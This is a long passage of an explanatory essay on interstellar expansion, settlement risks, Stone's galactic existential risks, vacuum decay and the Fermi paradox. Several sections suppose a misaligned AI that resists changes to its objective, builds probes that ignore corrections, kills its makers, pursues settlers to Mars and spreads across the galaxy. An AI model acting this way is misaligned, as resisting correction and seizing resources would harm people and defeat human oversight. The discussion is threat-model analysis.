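If goals did change, home might never find out. Olson treats the 16.6 billion light-years that light can still cover, Rmax, as a budget. Sending probes a distance R at a fraction v of the speed of light uses up R/v of it, and each signal between the new colony and home uses up R. If the colony sends the first signal and there is just enough time for n signals, one after another, then

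R/v + nR = Rmax

which gives

R = v × Rmax / (1 + vn)

With n = 0, R is the greatest distance the probes ever reach. For any other n, the radius is smaller by a factor of 1 + vn. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of the final volume that can exchange n signals with home is

1 / (1 + vn)³

Probes travelling at half the speed of light eventually reach 8.3 billion light-years. A new colony can ever signal home only if it is within 5.5 billion light-years, which is (1/1.5)³, or about 30 per cent, of the volume the probes reach. Only colonies in the nearest (1/2)³, or 12.5 per cent, of that volume can send a signal home and ever receive a reply.

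| Expansion speed | Volume that can never signal home | Volume that can never get a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 25% | 42% |
| 50% of light speed | 70% | 87.5% |
| 80% of light speed | 83% | 94% |
| 99% of light speed | 87% | 96% |

The calculation assumes standard cosmology and a civilisation that expands at a constant speed with no other civilisation in its way. Under these assumptions, communication has no limit except delay within a group of galaxies held together by gravity. A question and answer across the Milky Way would take about 200,000 years. NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, is about 6 million light-years away and could exchange about 2,770 signals with home before the expansion of space cut it off. The Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, could exchange about 70.

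If home can learn of a colony's mistake only from the colony itself, it can't correct that mistake in seven eighths of the territory. A mistake already in the objective at launch is easier to correct, because home might discover it without any report, or from a nearby colony with the same fault. A correction sent at light speed would also overtake the probes. If home sent it a million years after launch, it would catch a front moving at half the speed of light about a million light-years out, but the probes would already have settled everything nearer under the wrong objective.

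Home would have about 12 billion years to send such a correction to the whole territory. By then, the gaps between groups of galaxies will have roughly doubled, and a new signal will be able to reach only places that are now within about 8.3 billion light-years, the edge of this territory. A signal sent after about 16 billion years would miss more than half of it.

The probes would also have to accept corrections to their objectives. A probe that accepted a new objective by radio would be vulnerable to forged messages, so a careful designer might restrict such changes. A misaligned AI that had defeated every attempt to alter its own objective would probably build probes that ignored corrections, and the error-correcting methods that preserved their objective would also preserve this behavior.

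### Expansion without the original purpose

Probes could keep spreading even after losing their original objective. Olson argues that each colony needs only some reason to settle the next galaxy, and that the reason could differ from colony to colony.

Wiley found a similar effect in a simulation based on a 1998 model by Geoffrey Landis. In the original model, each new colony has a fixed chance of being the kind that founds others. If that chance is one in three and each colony has six neighbouring sites, expansion stops because colonies that stay put surround all the ones that would spread. Wiley gave each colony a small chance of switching between the two kinds at every step. Some colonies on the edge then started expanding again, and given enough time, settlement could reach every site. Wiley assumed the switching rate, but any rate above zero eventually had the same effect.

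A system that cared only about its home planet would have no reason to settle galaxies beyond signalling range. If it expanded at half the speed of light, it should stop at 5.5 billion light-years, leaving 70 per cent of the volume it could reach unsettled. It would have to put this limit into every probe before launch, and if drift erased the instruction in even one lineage of probes, that lineage could go on to settle the rest.

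## Whether distance would protect people on other planets

If a misaligned AI took over Earth, people already living on another planet might survive. Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, has used this as an argument for settling Mars. In a Vanity Fair interview quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Elon Musk*, he called the planet "a bolt-hole if A.I. goes rogue". But according to Gizmodo, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had told him in 2012 that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there too.

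### A settlement on Mars

Most of the disasters that a Mars settlement would guard against can't leave Earth. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, nuclear war, runaway changes in the atmosphere and the release of toxic chemicals. A misaligned AI could reach Mars by radio in 3 to 22 minutes, or by spacecraft in months. It might also already be running the settlement's machines.

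The difference matters because a second planet helps only against disasters that strike planets separately. Suppose each of n planets has a chance p per century of a fatal local disaster, and there is also a chance c of a disaster that reaches all of them. The chance that everyone dies is

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

If each planet independently faces a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, settling a second planet cuts the risk of losing every planet from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent risk of a shared catastrophe that would strike all planets, a second planet cuts the total risk from 14.5 per cent to about 6 per cent, and no number of further planets can bring it below 5 per cent. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts misaligned AI in this shared category, calling the risk "almost completely correlated" between planets in a passage quoted in the EA Forum essay *Space settlement and the time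 of perils*.

The essay disagrees with him, arguing that a hostile program needs someone to receive it and that some settlers might refuse to listen. People might leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to keep humanity alive, and cut off all communication. Some might use their own superintelligence to enforce the silence, and others might give up modern technology. Only a few such settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

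Both ways of staying isolated have problems. A settlement that built its own superintelligence would have to solve the alignment problem that Earth had just failed to solve. Giving up technology is hardly possible on Mars, where people would need machines to breathe. Truthdig's *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars* describes toxic soil, heavy radiation and air so thin that saliva would boil. It adds that even just after the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, Earth was more habitable than Mars is now, since some mammals survived. This is a good reason to prefer a bunker on Earth as a refuge from asteroids, but a weaker reason to prefer one as a refuge from AI, which could make Earth deadly for people without changing its climate.

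Current plans would not produce an isolated settlement. *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that SpaceX now intends to build a city on the Moon first, within about ten years. Robots would build it before any people arrived. Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, expects satellites to do the computing for these robots centrally. If a misaligned AI controlled those satellites, it would control the settlement's robots too. Musk has also proposed a more modest backup, which would preserve records but not people. *Запасной план для цивилизации* (Life.ru, December 2026) reports his suggestion of storing human knowledge on the Moon and Mars in case of a natural cataclysm, a world war or an AI out of control.

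Radio silence also gives no protection against a spacecraft. In the comments on *Space settlement and the time of perils*, one reader objected that an automated killer probe is far easier to send than a human colony, and that even Pluto is only about ten years away with present technology. The essay's defence was that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits. The reader replied that this applies equally to isolated islanders on Earth, and that an AI that would kill them because it wanted every available resource would have the same reason to go to Pluto.

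A misaligned AI might endanger a settlement on Mars without attacking it. A complete swarm of solar collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would block sunlight from both Earth and Mars, and the settlement would need nuclear power to survive.

A Mars settlement could be a refuge if it could live without supplies from Earth, ran on separate computers, and faced an AI that was unable or unwilling to come after it. This is most plausible if the AI kills everyone on Earth before it can maintain its own power stations, and then breaks down. Settlers could wait for the breakdown and then return to Earth. If the AI had the industry to expand and a reason to do so, the settlers would gain some time at most.

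Going to another star would not necessarily protect people. Suppose a ship leaves for a star 10 light-years away at 1 per cent of the speed of light, and a century later an AI sends a probe to the same star at half the speed of light. The probe overtakes the ship after about two years. By the time the settlers arrive, the AI's machines will have occupied the star for 880 years.

### Dangers that grow with the number of settlements

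Stone argues that spreading to many stars would make humanity less safe. Some hazards, such as a nearby exploding star, threaten only a civilisation that is still small. Others are galactic existential risks, meaning events able to destroy a spacefaring civilisation of any size. For each galactic risk on his list, Stone guesses how likely it is to be possible, and how likely it would be to end a galactic civilisation if it happened. The last column here gives the product of the two guesses.

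| Risk | Possible | Would end a galactic civilisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% | 10% |
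| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Societal collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 5% |

Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Stone also assumes that the list omits more than half of the real dangers, just as an ancient Roman could not have listed the ways AI might cause a collapse today.

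Superintelligence scores highest partly because it could use all the other items as weapons. Stone thinks that even a galaxy protected by an aligned superintelligence would probably fall to a hostile one built elsewhere, especially if the hostile system did not care about its own survival. He argues that destruction is easier than defence. For example, nuclear weapons could destroy any of today's countries within an hour, even though those countries took thousands of years to create.

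If the ten risks were independent, the chance that at least one was both possible and fatal would be 99.6 per cent. They are not independent, because the three highest probabilities all depend heavily on attack being stronger than defence. If that assumption is wrong and all three risks are excluded, the chance falls to 74 per cent.

Stone's main argument is about how small risks accumulate. If each of N independent star systems has a chance p per century of setting off such a disaster, the chance that at least one does is

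1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose each system has a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering a disaster in any given century. With a million systems, the total risk is 0.1 per cent per century. With a billion, it is 63 per cent per century, and the chance of avoiding a disaster for ten centuries is about 1 in 22,000. Stone concludes that some system will eventually trigger one, whatever its motive. He thinks the most likely motive is a wish to end suffering that already fills the galaxy.

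Commenting on Stone's essay, Ord calculated that 100 billion settled systems would together face as much of this risk in one century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries. To keep the total at 1 per cent per century, each system would have to limit its own risk to one in ten trillion. He thought this mattered most for dangers that nobody can defend against. He also thought the number of separately governed systems matters more than the number of people, because a well-run system need not be as dangerous as its most reckless citizen.

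Ord then combined this effect with the benefit of having backups. In his model, each planet has a chance p of destroying only itself and a chance q of destroying everyone, and planets that survive can resettle the ones that don't. The risk per century with n planets is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)(1 − q)ⁿ

With p at 10 per cent and q at one in a million, the results are:

| Planets | Risk of losing everyone, per century |
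|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

With Ord's inputs, six planets is the safest number. He chose those inputs arbitrarily, and a different q would give a different best number, but the risk would still fall at first and then rise as planets are added. A misaligned AI that could spread between stars is one of the risks included in q, so every additional planet able to build one adds to the danger.

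### If the systems are not independent

The 63 per cent figure assumes that a billion systems each face the risk independently. Suppose they all relied on the same safeguard, and it had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of failing everywhere at once. Each system would be as likely to cause a disaster as before, but the risk to the galaxy would fall from 63 per cent to one in a billion.

Real safeguards would probably fall in between. If a shared design cut each system's own risk a thousandfold, a billion systems would have a combined risk of 0.1 per cent per century. Adding a 1 per cent chance per century of a fault common to all of them would raise the total to about 1.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the shared fault.

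Michael St Jules, another commenter, suspected that Stone was treating the risks as more independent than they are. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so a given disaster is possible either for everyone or for nobody. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the disaster is physically impossible, and a 10 per cent chance that each system has a one-in-100-million risk per century. The average risk per system is still one in a billion. With a billion systems, however, the chance of disaster is about 10 per cent in the first century and never rises above 10 per cent, however long the civilisation lasts. If the first century passes safely, the chance that the disaster is possible drops to about five in a million.

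Stone agreed that a galaxy that had survived unexpectedly long could be very confident it was safe. But he doubted that anyone could distinguish zero risk from a tiny one, and over billions of years a tiny risk would be enough to cause disaster.

A commenter called OscarD saw a disadvantage in making star systems more alike, because it would leave less room for liberty and different ways of living. A misaligned AI might not care about either. If its copies stayed faithful to the original, they would share safeguards from the start, so a galaxy of them might be less prone to accidents than a galaxy of independent human societies.

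### Attack and defence across light-years

Stone admitted that most people he had talked to disagreed with his view that attack is stronger than defence. Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *AGI and lock-in*, was among those who disagreed in the comments. To destroy something very far away, an attacker must concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny target that can move unpredictably. An attacker one light-year away sees where a space habitat was a year ago, and the beam takes another year to arrive. If the habitat accelerates at only a millionth of a metre per second squared, it can be 2 million kilometres from its expected position by then.

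Planets can't dodge like this, but distance also spreads the beam. At one light-year, an infrared laser with a mirror one kilometre wide would light up an area about 23,000 kilometres across, nearly twice the width of Earth. A larger mirror would focus the beam better, but one reader of *Space settlement and the time of perils* noted that the attacker would have to build this enormous structure where the target might see it. The reader added that defenders could put up mirrors or spread out so that no single target was essential.

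Self-replicating probes avoid the aiming problem by travelling to the target. Stone quotes the novelist Charlie Stross, who imagines a single malicious civilisation releasing probes that multiply and shoot at any planet showing signs of technology. Finnveden doubts that this would end an advanced civilisation, because it could watch for the probes and destroy them before they became numerous. The probes would be much more dangerous to a planet that had just developed radio.

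He thought there was a less than even chance that attackers have the advantage in space. He also expected people to find a solution if settlement would be disastrous, because interstellar travel is slow and difficult enough that very capable AI should be developed first. Another commenter, Buck, suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law. Finnveden said this depends on people solving alignment. Misaligned monitors would themselves be a danger to the settlers.

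The case for a defender's advantage also depends on the two sides having similar resources. A Mars settlement with a few power stations would have far fewer resources than an AI that controlled Earth's industry, let alone one that had taken apart Mercury. Even if distance protected established star systems from each other, it might not protect a new settlement from the planet it had left.

### Vacuum decay

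Vacuum decay would make the debate about defence irrelevant, because nobody knows how to stop it. The vacuum, meaning the state of the fields that fill empty space, may be only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If some region dropped to a lower-energy state, a bubble of altered physics would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. This should almost never happen by itself, but an advanced civilisation might be able to cause it.

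Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 105 physicists and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6 per cent chance that the vacuum is metastable, but their answers varied widely. Six chose 50 per cent, often because they didn't know. Seven answered between 70 and 95 per cent, because the current theory of particle physics predicts metastability. Seven answered 10 per cent or less, many because they expect that theory to fail at very high energies.

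The physicists then had to say whether, if the vacuum is metastable, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Eleven of the 20 said there was no chance. Some argued that the early universe was so hot and dense that decay would already have happened. Five gave at least 90 per cent, on the grounds that such a civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow, perhaps with artificial black holes or a particle accelerator the size of a star. Finnveden rejected that principle. Physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

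Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 per cent for this question, but the individual answers they describe imply at least 25 per cent, so either the average or the descriptions must contain a mistake. With either figure, multiplying the averages for the two questions gives roughly a 10 per cent chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay. Stone's table uses 50 per cent because he was persuaded that anything physically possible can be made to happen. If we use 10 per cent instead and assume defence is stronger than attack, the chance that anything on his list is both possible and fatal falls from 74 to 53 per cent. Most of the remaining chance comes from his guesses about even more speculative physics.

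The survey is weak evidence. Its twenty volunteers can't represent a whole field, and Stone and colleagues suspect that some gave low answers because they feared headlines about dangerous experiments.

Distance protects against vacuum decay if it is great enough. If a colony is so far away that its signals can never reach home, a disaster that starts there and spreads no faster than light can't reach home either. But this only protects regions billions of light-years apart, so the colony's neighbours would not be protected.

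### Whether settlers would fight one another

Stone's accidents could happen even if everyone were peaceful, but the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres expect war. In his book *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney argues that expansion into space increases the danger to humanity. He compares a settled Solar System to the scattered islands of Polynesia "with hydrogen bombs", in a passage quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. He suggests that giant lasers might strike across the inner Solar System about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth, but accepts that the distances further out would prevent this. The essay argues in response that weapons matter less when they take a long time to arrive, and that societies with little contact, such as Bolivia and Bhutan, have little to fight about.

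Torres extended Deudney's ideas to whole galaxies and summarised the argument in the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). Settlers on different worlds would evolve, redesign their bodies and brains, and develop their own religions and politics. Eventually they might not understand one another, or even believe the others were conscious. Each would arm itself in case the others were hostile, and the others would take this as a threat. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when nobody wants one.

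On Earth, governments and deterrence help to prevent such wars. Torres thinks neither would work between stars. An order from Earth would take at least 20 years to reach the planet Gliese 581 d, and a reply would take another 20. Deterrence requires the victim of an attack to know who was responsible, which would be very hard among billions of civilisations. A society without either protection might decide to strike first. Torres concludes that people should delay settlement for as long as possible.

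Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replied that Torres treats all distances alike. He argued that delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System are trivial, and that delays of years or decades resemble those that ancient empires managed. In his view, only delays of thousands of years or more would have some of the effects that Torres describes. He also expects beings that are no longer biological to lose the aggression their ancestors evolved.

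He thinks war between stars would make little sense even if they stayed aggressive. Defenders would have far better information and supply lines, and they could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Attackers who wanted resources could go to one of billions of undefended stars instead. He also considers weapons that could destroy a galaxy, and calculates that pulling all the Milky Way's stars apart would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. It would also take tens of millions of years.

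These are good objections to Torres, but several don't apply to a misaligned AI. Ćirković makes an exception for opponents with hugely unequal technology, though he thinks such a gap is very unlikely between two human factions. An AI facing a small settlement could have that kind of advantage. A system trying to take every star would take the undefended ones first and the others later. It could also end human civilisation in the galaxy by taking over planets one at a time, without moving any stars.

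Ćirković argues that absurd machine goals would die out, because he expects an AI that maximises spaceships to defeat one that maximises paperclips. But a paperclip maximiser could build spaceships first and leave the paperclips until it had no rivals, like probes that expand before pursuing their objective.

Ćirković also objects to Torres's argument on moral grounds. If diversity leads to war, he argues, it will do so on Earth too, where enemies are much easier to reach, so the argument would justify suppressing diversity everywhere. He finds this repugnant and blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. He adds that if humanity stayed on Earth, it would remain exposed to natural disasters there and would leave the galaxy to any other species that wanted it. Torres's argument assumes that no such species exists.

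### Governing settlement before it starts

Stone wants a ban on interstellar travel until people understand the dangers and know how to govern a galaxy. According to the forecasts he cites, the first human interstellar mission will probably come around 2248, with a one-in-four chance by 2116. He accepts that a premature launch might not be a permanent mistake, because people on a faster ship could catch up with slow early settlers and persuade them to accept a common government. Catching up would be much harder if the settlers had built self-replicating probes.

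Some supporters of expansion also see no hurry. According to an essay in Nautilus that favours settling the galaxy, future generations should make the final decision, and people today should keep civilisation intact. Waiting even a million years would put very few galaxies out of reach. Getting everyone to wait is the harder problem, because a single group could start the expansion.

In Stone's view, a system of government able to prevent galactic disasters would have to meet six conditions:

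1. It spreads ahead of settlers, or at least with them, throughout the affectable universe.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a galactic existential risk or to astronomical suffering.
4. It can observe any activity that might lead there.
5. It has the power to stop anyone from causing either.
6. It can detect new alien civilisations and cooperate with them or bring them into the system.

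Stone remarks that the third, fourth and fifth conditions more or less describe God, and that people might need to build a superintelligence to meet them. Ord had imagined a less demanding solution, a constitution forbidding all settlements to attack one another or prepare advanced weapons. He came to think this would not be enough because it would not prevent accidents. He suggested that most settlements might have to lack the ability to cause a galactic disaster. Their inhabitants could live with simple technology or inside virtual worlds, or the settlements could have no people and only collect energy.

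In a sequel published in February 2026, Stone argued that disaster becomes inevitable only if there are many actors in space, they are powerful, and their values and decisions diverge. Removing any one of these features would reduce the danger. An enforcer could limit how many stars each civilisation owned, although it might become corrupt or cause a disaster itself. Identical AI systems could run every star system and receive updates from one centre, but the centre would be a single point of failure. Or people could expand only in virtual worlds and send machines to other stars to gather resources.

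Stone was less alarmed by this time. His estimate of the chance that galactic existential risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varied from day to day between 20 and 70 per cent, and he now expected physics to favour defence. He thought AI alignment was the most useful thing to work on for now, and declined to pick a favourite plan in case that helped lock it in.

The main worry about any such government is lock-in, because nobody could correct a system that nobody can overthrow unless its makers had included a way to do so. If its definition of a catastrophe were slightly wrong, it would be a misaligned AI that people had sent out deliberately, and it would enforce the mistake on every settlement. Settlers would have nowhere to escape to, because it would travel ahead of them.

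Aviel Parrack, who commented on Stone's essay, had long opposed strong government in space because of the danger of tyranny. Parrack now thinks it may be necessary, but would let later generations amend its definitions of catastrophe and tyranny. Stone has suggested sending out changes from the centre like software updates, and has raised the possibility of a back door that would allow a galactic disaster if the government failed to prevent astronomical suffering. Each of these measures would make an error easier to correct or end, but would also give a hostile AI something to attack.

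The protection is worth the danger only if disaster is likely enough without it. If Stone's original essay is right that ruin is practically certain, even a government with a high chance of a permanent error would be an improvement. In the example with a 90 per cent chance that physics rules the disaster out, the risk never exceeds 10 per cent. A government that removed this risk but had a 15 per cent chance of locking in an equally bad error would leave people worse off than no government.

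## What the absence of visible alien machines implies

If civilisations often built misaligned AI that spread at high speed, some would probably have done so long before humans existed. Their machines could have crossed the Milky Way in a few million years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. Astronomy therefore offers a rough test of the scenario, because if it were true, either people should see large regions of space that machines have altered, or humans should not exist.

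The test does not depend on what most aliens want. Olson notes that even if most advanced species had no worldly ambitions, some could still build a superintelligence carelessly.

### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the huge number of places where intelligent life might have arisen and the lack of any sign of it. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where everybody was over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. According to Universe Today, Fermi never published the question, and Michael Hart first set out the argument formally in 1975. In 1980, Frank Tipler strengthened it by arguing that self-replicating probes could fill a galaxy without carrying passengers.

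Machines that captured most of a galaxy's starlight would have to release the energy as heat, which infrared telescopes could detect. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites a survey of about 100,000 galaxies that found none where a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight, and only a few where the share could be above 50 per cent. The survey could have missed a civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light.

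The economist Robin Hanson introduced the term "Great Filter" in 1998 for whatever stops lifeless matter from turning into a civilisation that spreads through space. The economist Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, uses a simple formula for it, which he takes from Verendel and Häggström:

expected number of expanding civilisations = N × p × q

N is the number of planets where life could start, p is the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation like ours, and q is the chance that this civilisation then spreads through space. One estimate would put N at about 7 × 10²⁰. If none of those planets has produced an expanding civilisation, p × q is probably no more than about 10⁻²¹.

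The absence of visible alien machines limits only the combined probability that a planet produces a civilization like ours and that such a civilization then spreads visibly through space. Humanity has already passed the filter if the first step is the very unlikely one, but the filter is still ahead if it is the second. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) recounts that Bostrom hoped probes would find Mars lifeless for this reason. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it would probably start easily, and the filter would be more likely to lie in our future.

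A misaligned AI that killed its makers and then filled the galaxy would count as an expanding civilisation in this formula. It would raise q, so it can't explain why q is low.

### Whether AI could be the filter

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) argues that AI may destroy nearly every civilisation before it settles a second planet. AI can advance very quickly because it is mainly a problem of computation, while settling other planets takes energy, new materials and protection from harsh environments. A civilisation would therefore develop superintelligence while everyone still lived on one planet. By then, rival groups might have given AI control of their weapons and started a nuclear war by mistake. Or the superintelligence might regard its makers as a nuisance and release a deadly virus.

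Garrett puts the lifetime of a technical civilisation at 100 to 200 years and uses the Drake equation to estimate how many should exist in the galaxy now:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_t × L

In the Drake equation, N is the number of civilisations sending radio signals. R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share with planets, and n_e is the number of suitable planets in each system. The next three terms are the shares of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then technology, and L is how long a civilisation lasts. Garrett assumes that the first three terms multiply to 0.1 and that the next three do too, so one new civilisation appears every century. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, the galaxy contains only one or two at a time, and telescopes that see a small patch of sky would easily miss them.

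This could explain the lack of radio signals, but it makes the lack of machines more puzzling. At one civilisation per century, ten million would have appeared in the last billion years. If surviving superintelligences had replaced them, all ten million could have expanded, and fewer than one in ten million can have done so. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, make the same basic objection that an unfriendly AI can't explain the silence by itself, because it could start its own wave of colonisation.

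Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to spreading through the galaxy, and he takes their absence as further support for a filter. For AI to be that filter, it would have to destroy both its makers and itself. That could happen if a system killed its makers before it could run an industry without them, or if rival systems destroyed each other. One or the other would have to happen almost every time because, as Sandberg and colleagues note, a disaster that destroyed 99 per cent of civilisations would do little to resolve the paradox. Turchin and Denkenberger find it hard to imagine a disaster that no civilisation escapes, since some species might, for example, unite before inventing nuclear weapons.

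Self-replicating probes could carry on after the civilisation that launched them had collapsed. Ellery therefore considers any filter that comes after such probes irrelevant to the Fermi paradox.

Garrett's case also depends on optimistic figures for life and intelligence. He acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below his 0.1. With those values, the galaxy would be quiet even if AI were harmless.

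### The possibility that nobody else is there

Sandberg and colleagues think the Fermi paradox comes mostly from treating guesses as known numbers. In their toy example, the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is at its midpoint of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is equally likely to take any value in its range, the probability of an empty galaxy rises to 21 per cent, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny.

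"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" then applies this method to the Drake equation. The resulting estimate of the number of civilisations in the galaxy has a mean of 27 million but a median of only 0.32. Before taking into account that we have seen no sign of aliens, the paper finds a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Including that evidence raises the figures to 53–99.6 per cent and 39–85 per cent. The low ends use only the searches of nearby stars for signals, while the high ends use the fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy.

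The silence mainly lowers their estimate of how often life begins. Depending on the evidence used, the median of that estimate falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by less than half. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct.

Sandberg and colleagues' result depends on enormous uncertainty about the origin of life, which they represent with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) uses a much narrower range and finds only a 36 per cent chance that the galaxy is empty, and about a 0.1 per cent chance that the universe is. De Visscher rules out extremely rare life because theories that need a vast multiverse to explain it are untestable. That may be a good reason not to study such theories, but it isn't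 evidence that life is more common. Sandberg and colleagues report that their conclusion about the filter holds unless the uncertainty about its past steps is below about seven orders of magnitude.

If no other civilization has ever existed in the part of the universe we can observe, we can't learn from astronomy whether misaligned AI tends to spread, because nobody was there to build it.

### Grabby aliens

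The universe could also contain many expanding civilisations that nobody on Earth can see yet. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calls such civilisations "grabby". In its model, a grabby civilisation expands in every direction at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another displaces it. No new civilisation like ours can arise inside its territory. The model does not depend on motives, so a misaligned AI that behaved this way would count as grabby.

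One of the model's three parameters is a power, n, which reflects how many very unlikely steps evolution must complete. If each step would normally take much longer than a planet remains habitable, the chance of completing all of them by time t is proportional to tⁿ. With n = 6, doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely.

Hanson and colleagues estimate n from Earth's history. On planets where all the steps succeed, the gaps between steps and the time left over at the end all have the same average length. Earth has a window of about 5.4 billion years, so with e steps the average gap is 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Using the roughly 1.1 billion years left for complex life as the average gap gives e ≈ 3.9, while using the roughly 0.4 billion years life took to appear gives e ≈ 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use n = 6 as a middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

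The second parameter sets how often grabby civilisations appear. The estimate assumes that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby soon, and that this date would be typical of when such civilisations start. The present age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, is therefore treated as a random sample from their starting dates.

The third is the speed of expansion, which they infer from the empty sky. Suppose many civilisations started T years ago. Light has reached us from those within T light-years, and machines travelling at a fraction v of the speed of light have reached us from those within vT light-years. So among the civilisations whose light has reached us, the share whose machines have not is 1 − v³.

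| Expansion speed | Warning before machines arrive from 1 billion light-years away | Share visible before arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 9 billion years | 99.9% |
| 50% of light speed | 1 billion years | 87.5% |
| 90% of light speed | 110 million years | 27% |
| 99% of light speed | 10 million years | 3% |

The warning times ignore the expansion of space. Slow expanders would be visible for a long time as patches in the sky, mostly far larger than the full Moon. Fast expanders arrive soon after their light does, which leaves little time to see them, and a civilisation like ours can arise only where they have not yet arrived. An empty sky is therefore much less surprising if expansion is fast. Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below a third of the speed of light are strongly disfavoured and conclude that grabby aliens expand at over half the speed of light.

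With these values, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. They arise about once per million galaxies, so their starting points are very roughly 800 million light-years apart. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants would meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years if they expanded too, and later if they did not.

The main evidence for the model is that humanity seems to have appeared very early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some about two thousand times as long. If planets around long-lived stars are habitable and life needs several hard steps, nearly all civilisations should arise in the distant future. Grabby aliens would explain our early date because they will soon leave no empty space where later civilisations could arise. The puzzle mostly disappears if small, long-lived stars can't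 support advanced life. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes life must follow a path close to Earth's.

The model sets its three parameters from three facts, none of which is an observation of an alien, so little evidence is left to test it. If the model is right, the absence of visible alien machines is weak evidence against spreading AI, because machines could already control half the universe without anyone on Earth knowing.

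The absence of visible alien machines limits how often civilisations like ours can lead to an expanding AI. Hanson and colleagues calculate that there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby (expanding) one before we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in the Milky Way. If more than about one civilisation in 10,000 turned into expanding AI, our galaxy has probably never had another civilisation.

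### What a failed search implies for human survival

In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Ord (2021) ask how forecasts of humanity's future should change if a search found no expanding civilisations. They start with the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule under which we reason as if we were chosen at random from all possible observers. This favours theories on which more observers would be in our position.

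Here, our position is that of a young civilisation in empty space. More civilisations can be in it if few of them go on to expand, or if those that expand do so slowly and leave more room. Olson and Ord start with wide uncertainty about how often civilisations arise. They then show that the self-indication assumption changes the probability P of each value of q and v as follows:

P(q) → P(q)/q and P(v) → P(v)/v³

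Both results are then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If someone initially thinks q is equally likely to be 50 or 0.5 per cent, the update raises the probability of the lower value to 99 per cent. If they think the achievable expansion speed is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent of the speed of light, the probability of the lower speed rises to 99.9 per cent.

A search that finds nothing reverses some of the change in the estimate of the expansion speed v. If we exist in empty space because civilisations expand slowly, many slow expanders should be visible. If a search could detect half of the visible expanding civilisations and found none, the probability of the lower speed would fall from 99.9 to 63 per cent. A perfect search that found none would return it to 50 per cent. Astronomers have found none so far, but Olson and Ord leave open how many the astronomers' data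 should have revealed.

Such searches don't change the estimate of q, because astronomers can count only the civilisations that expand. A universe with many young civilisations that rarely expand would look the same as one with few that often do. The pessimism about q goes away only if humanity succeeds in expanding, and by then it is too late to prepare.

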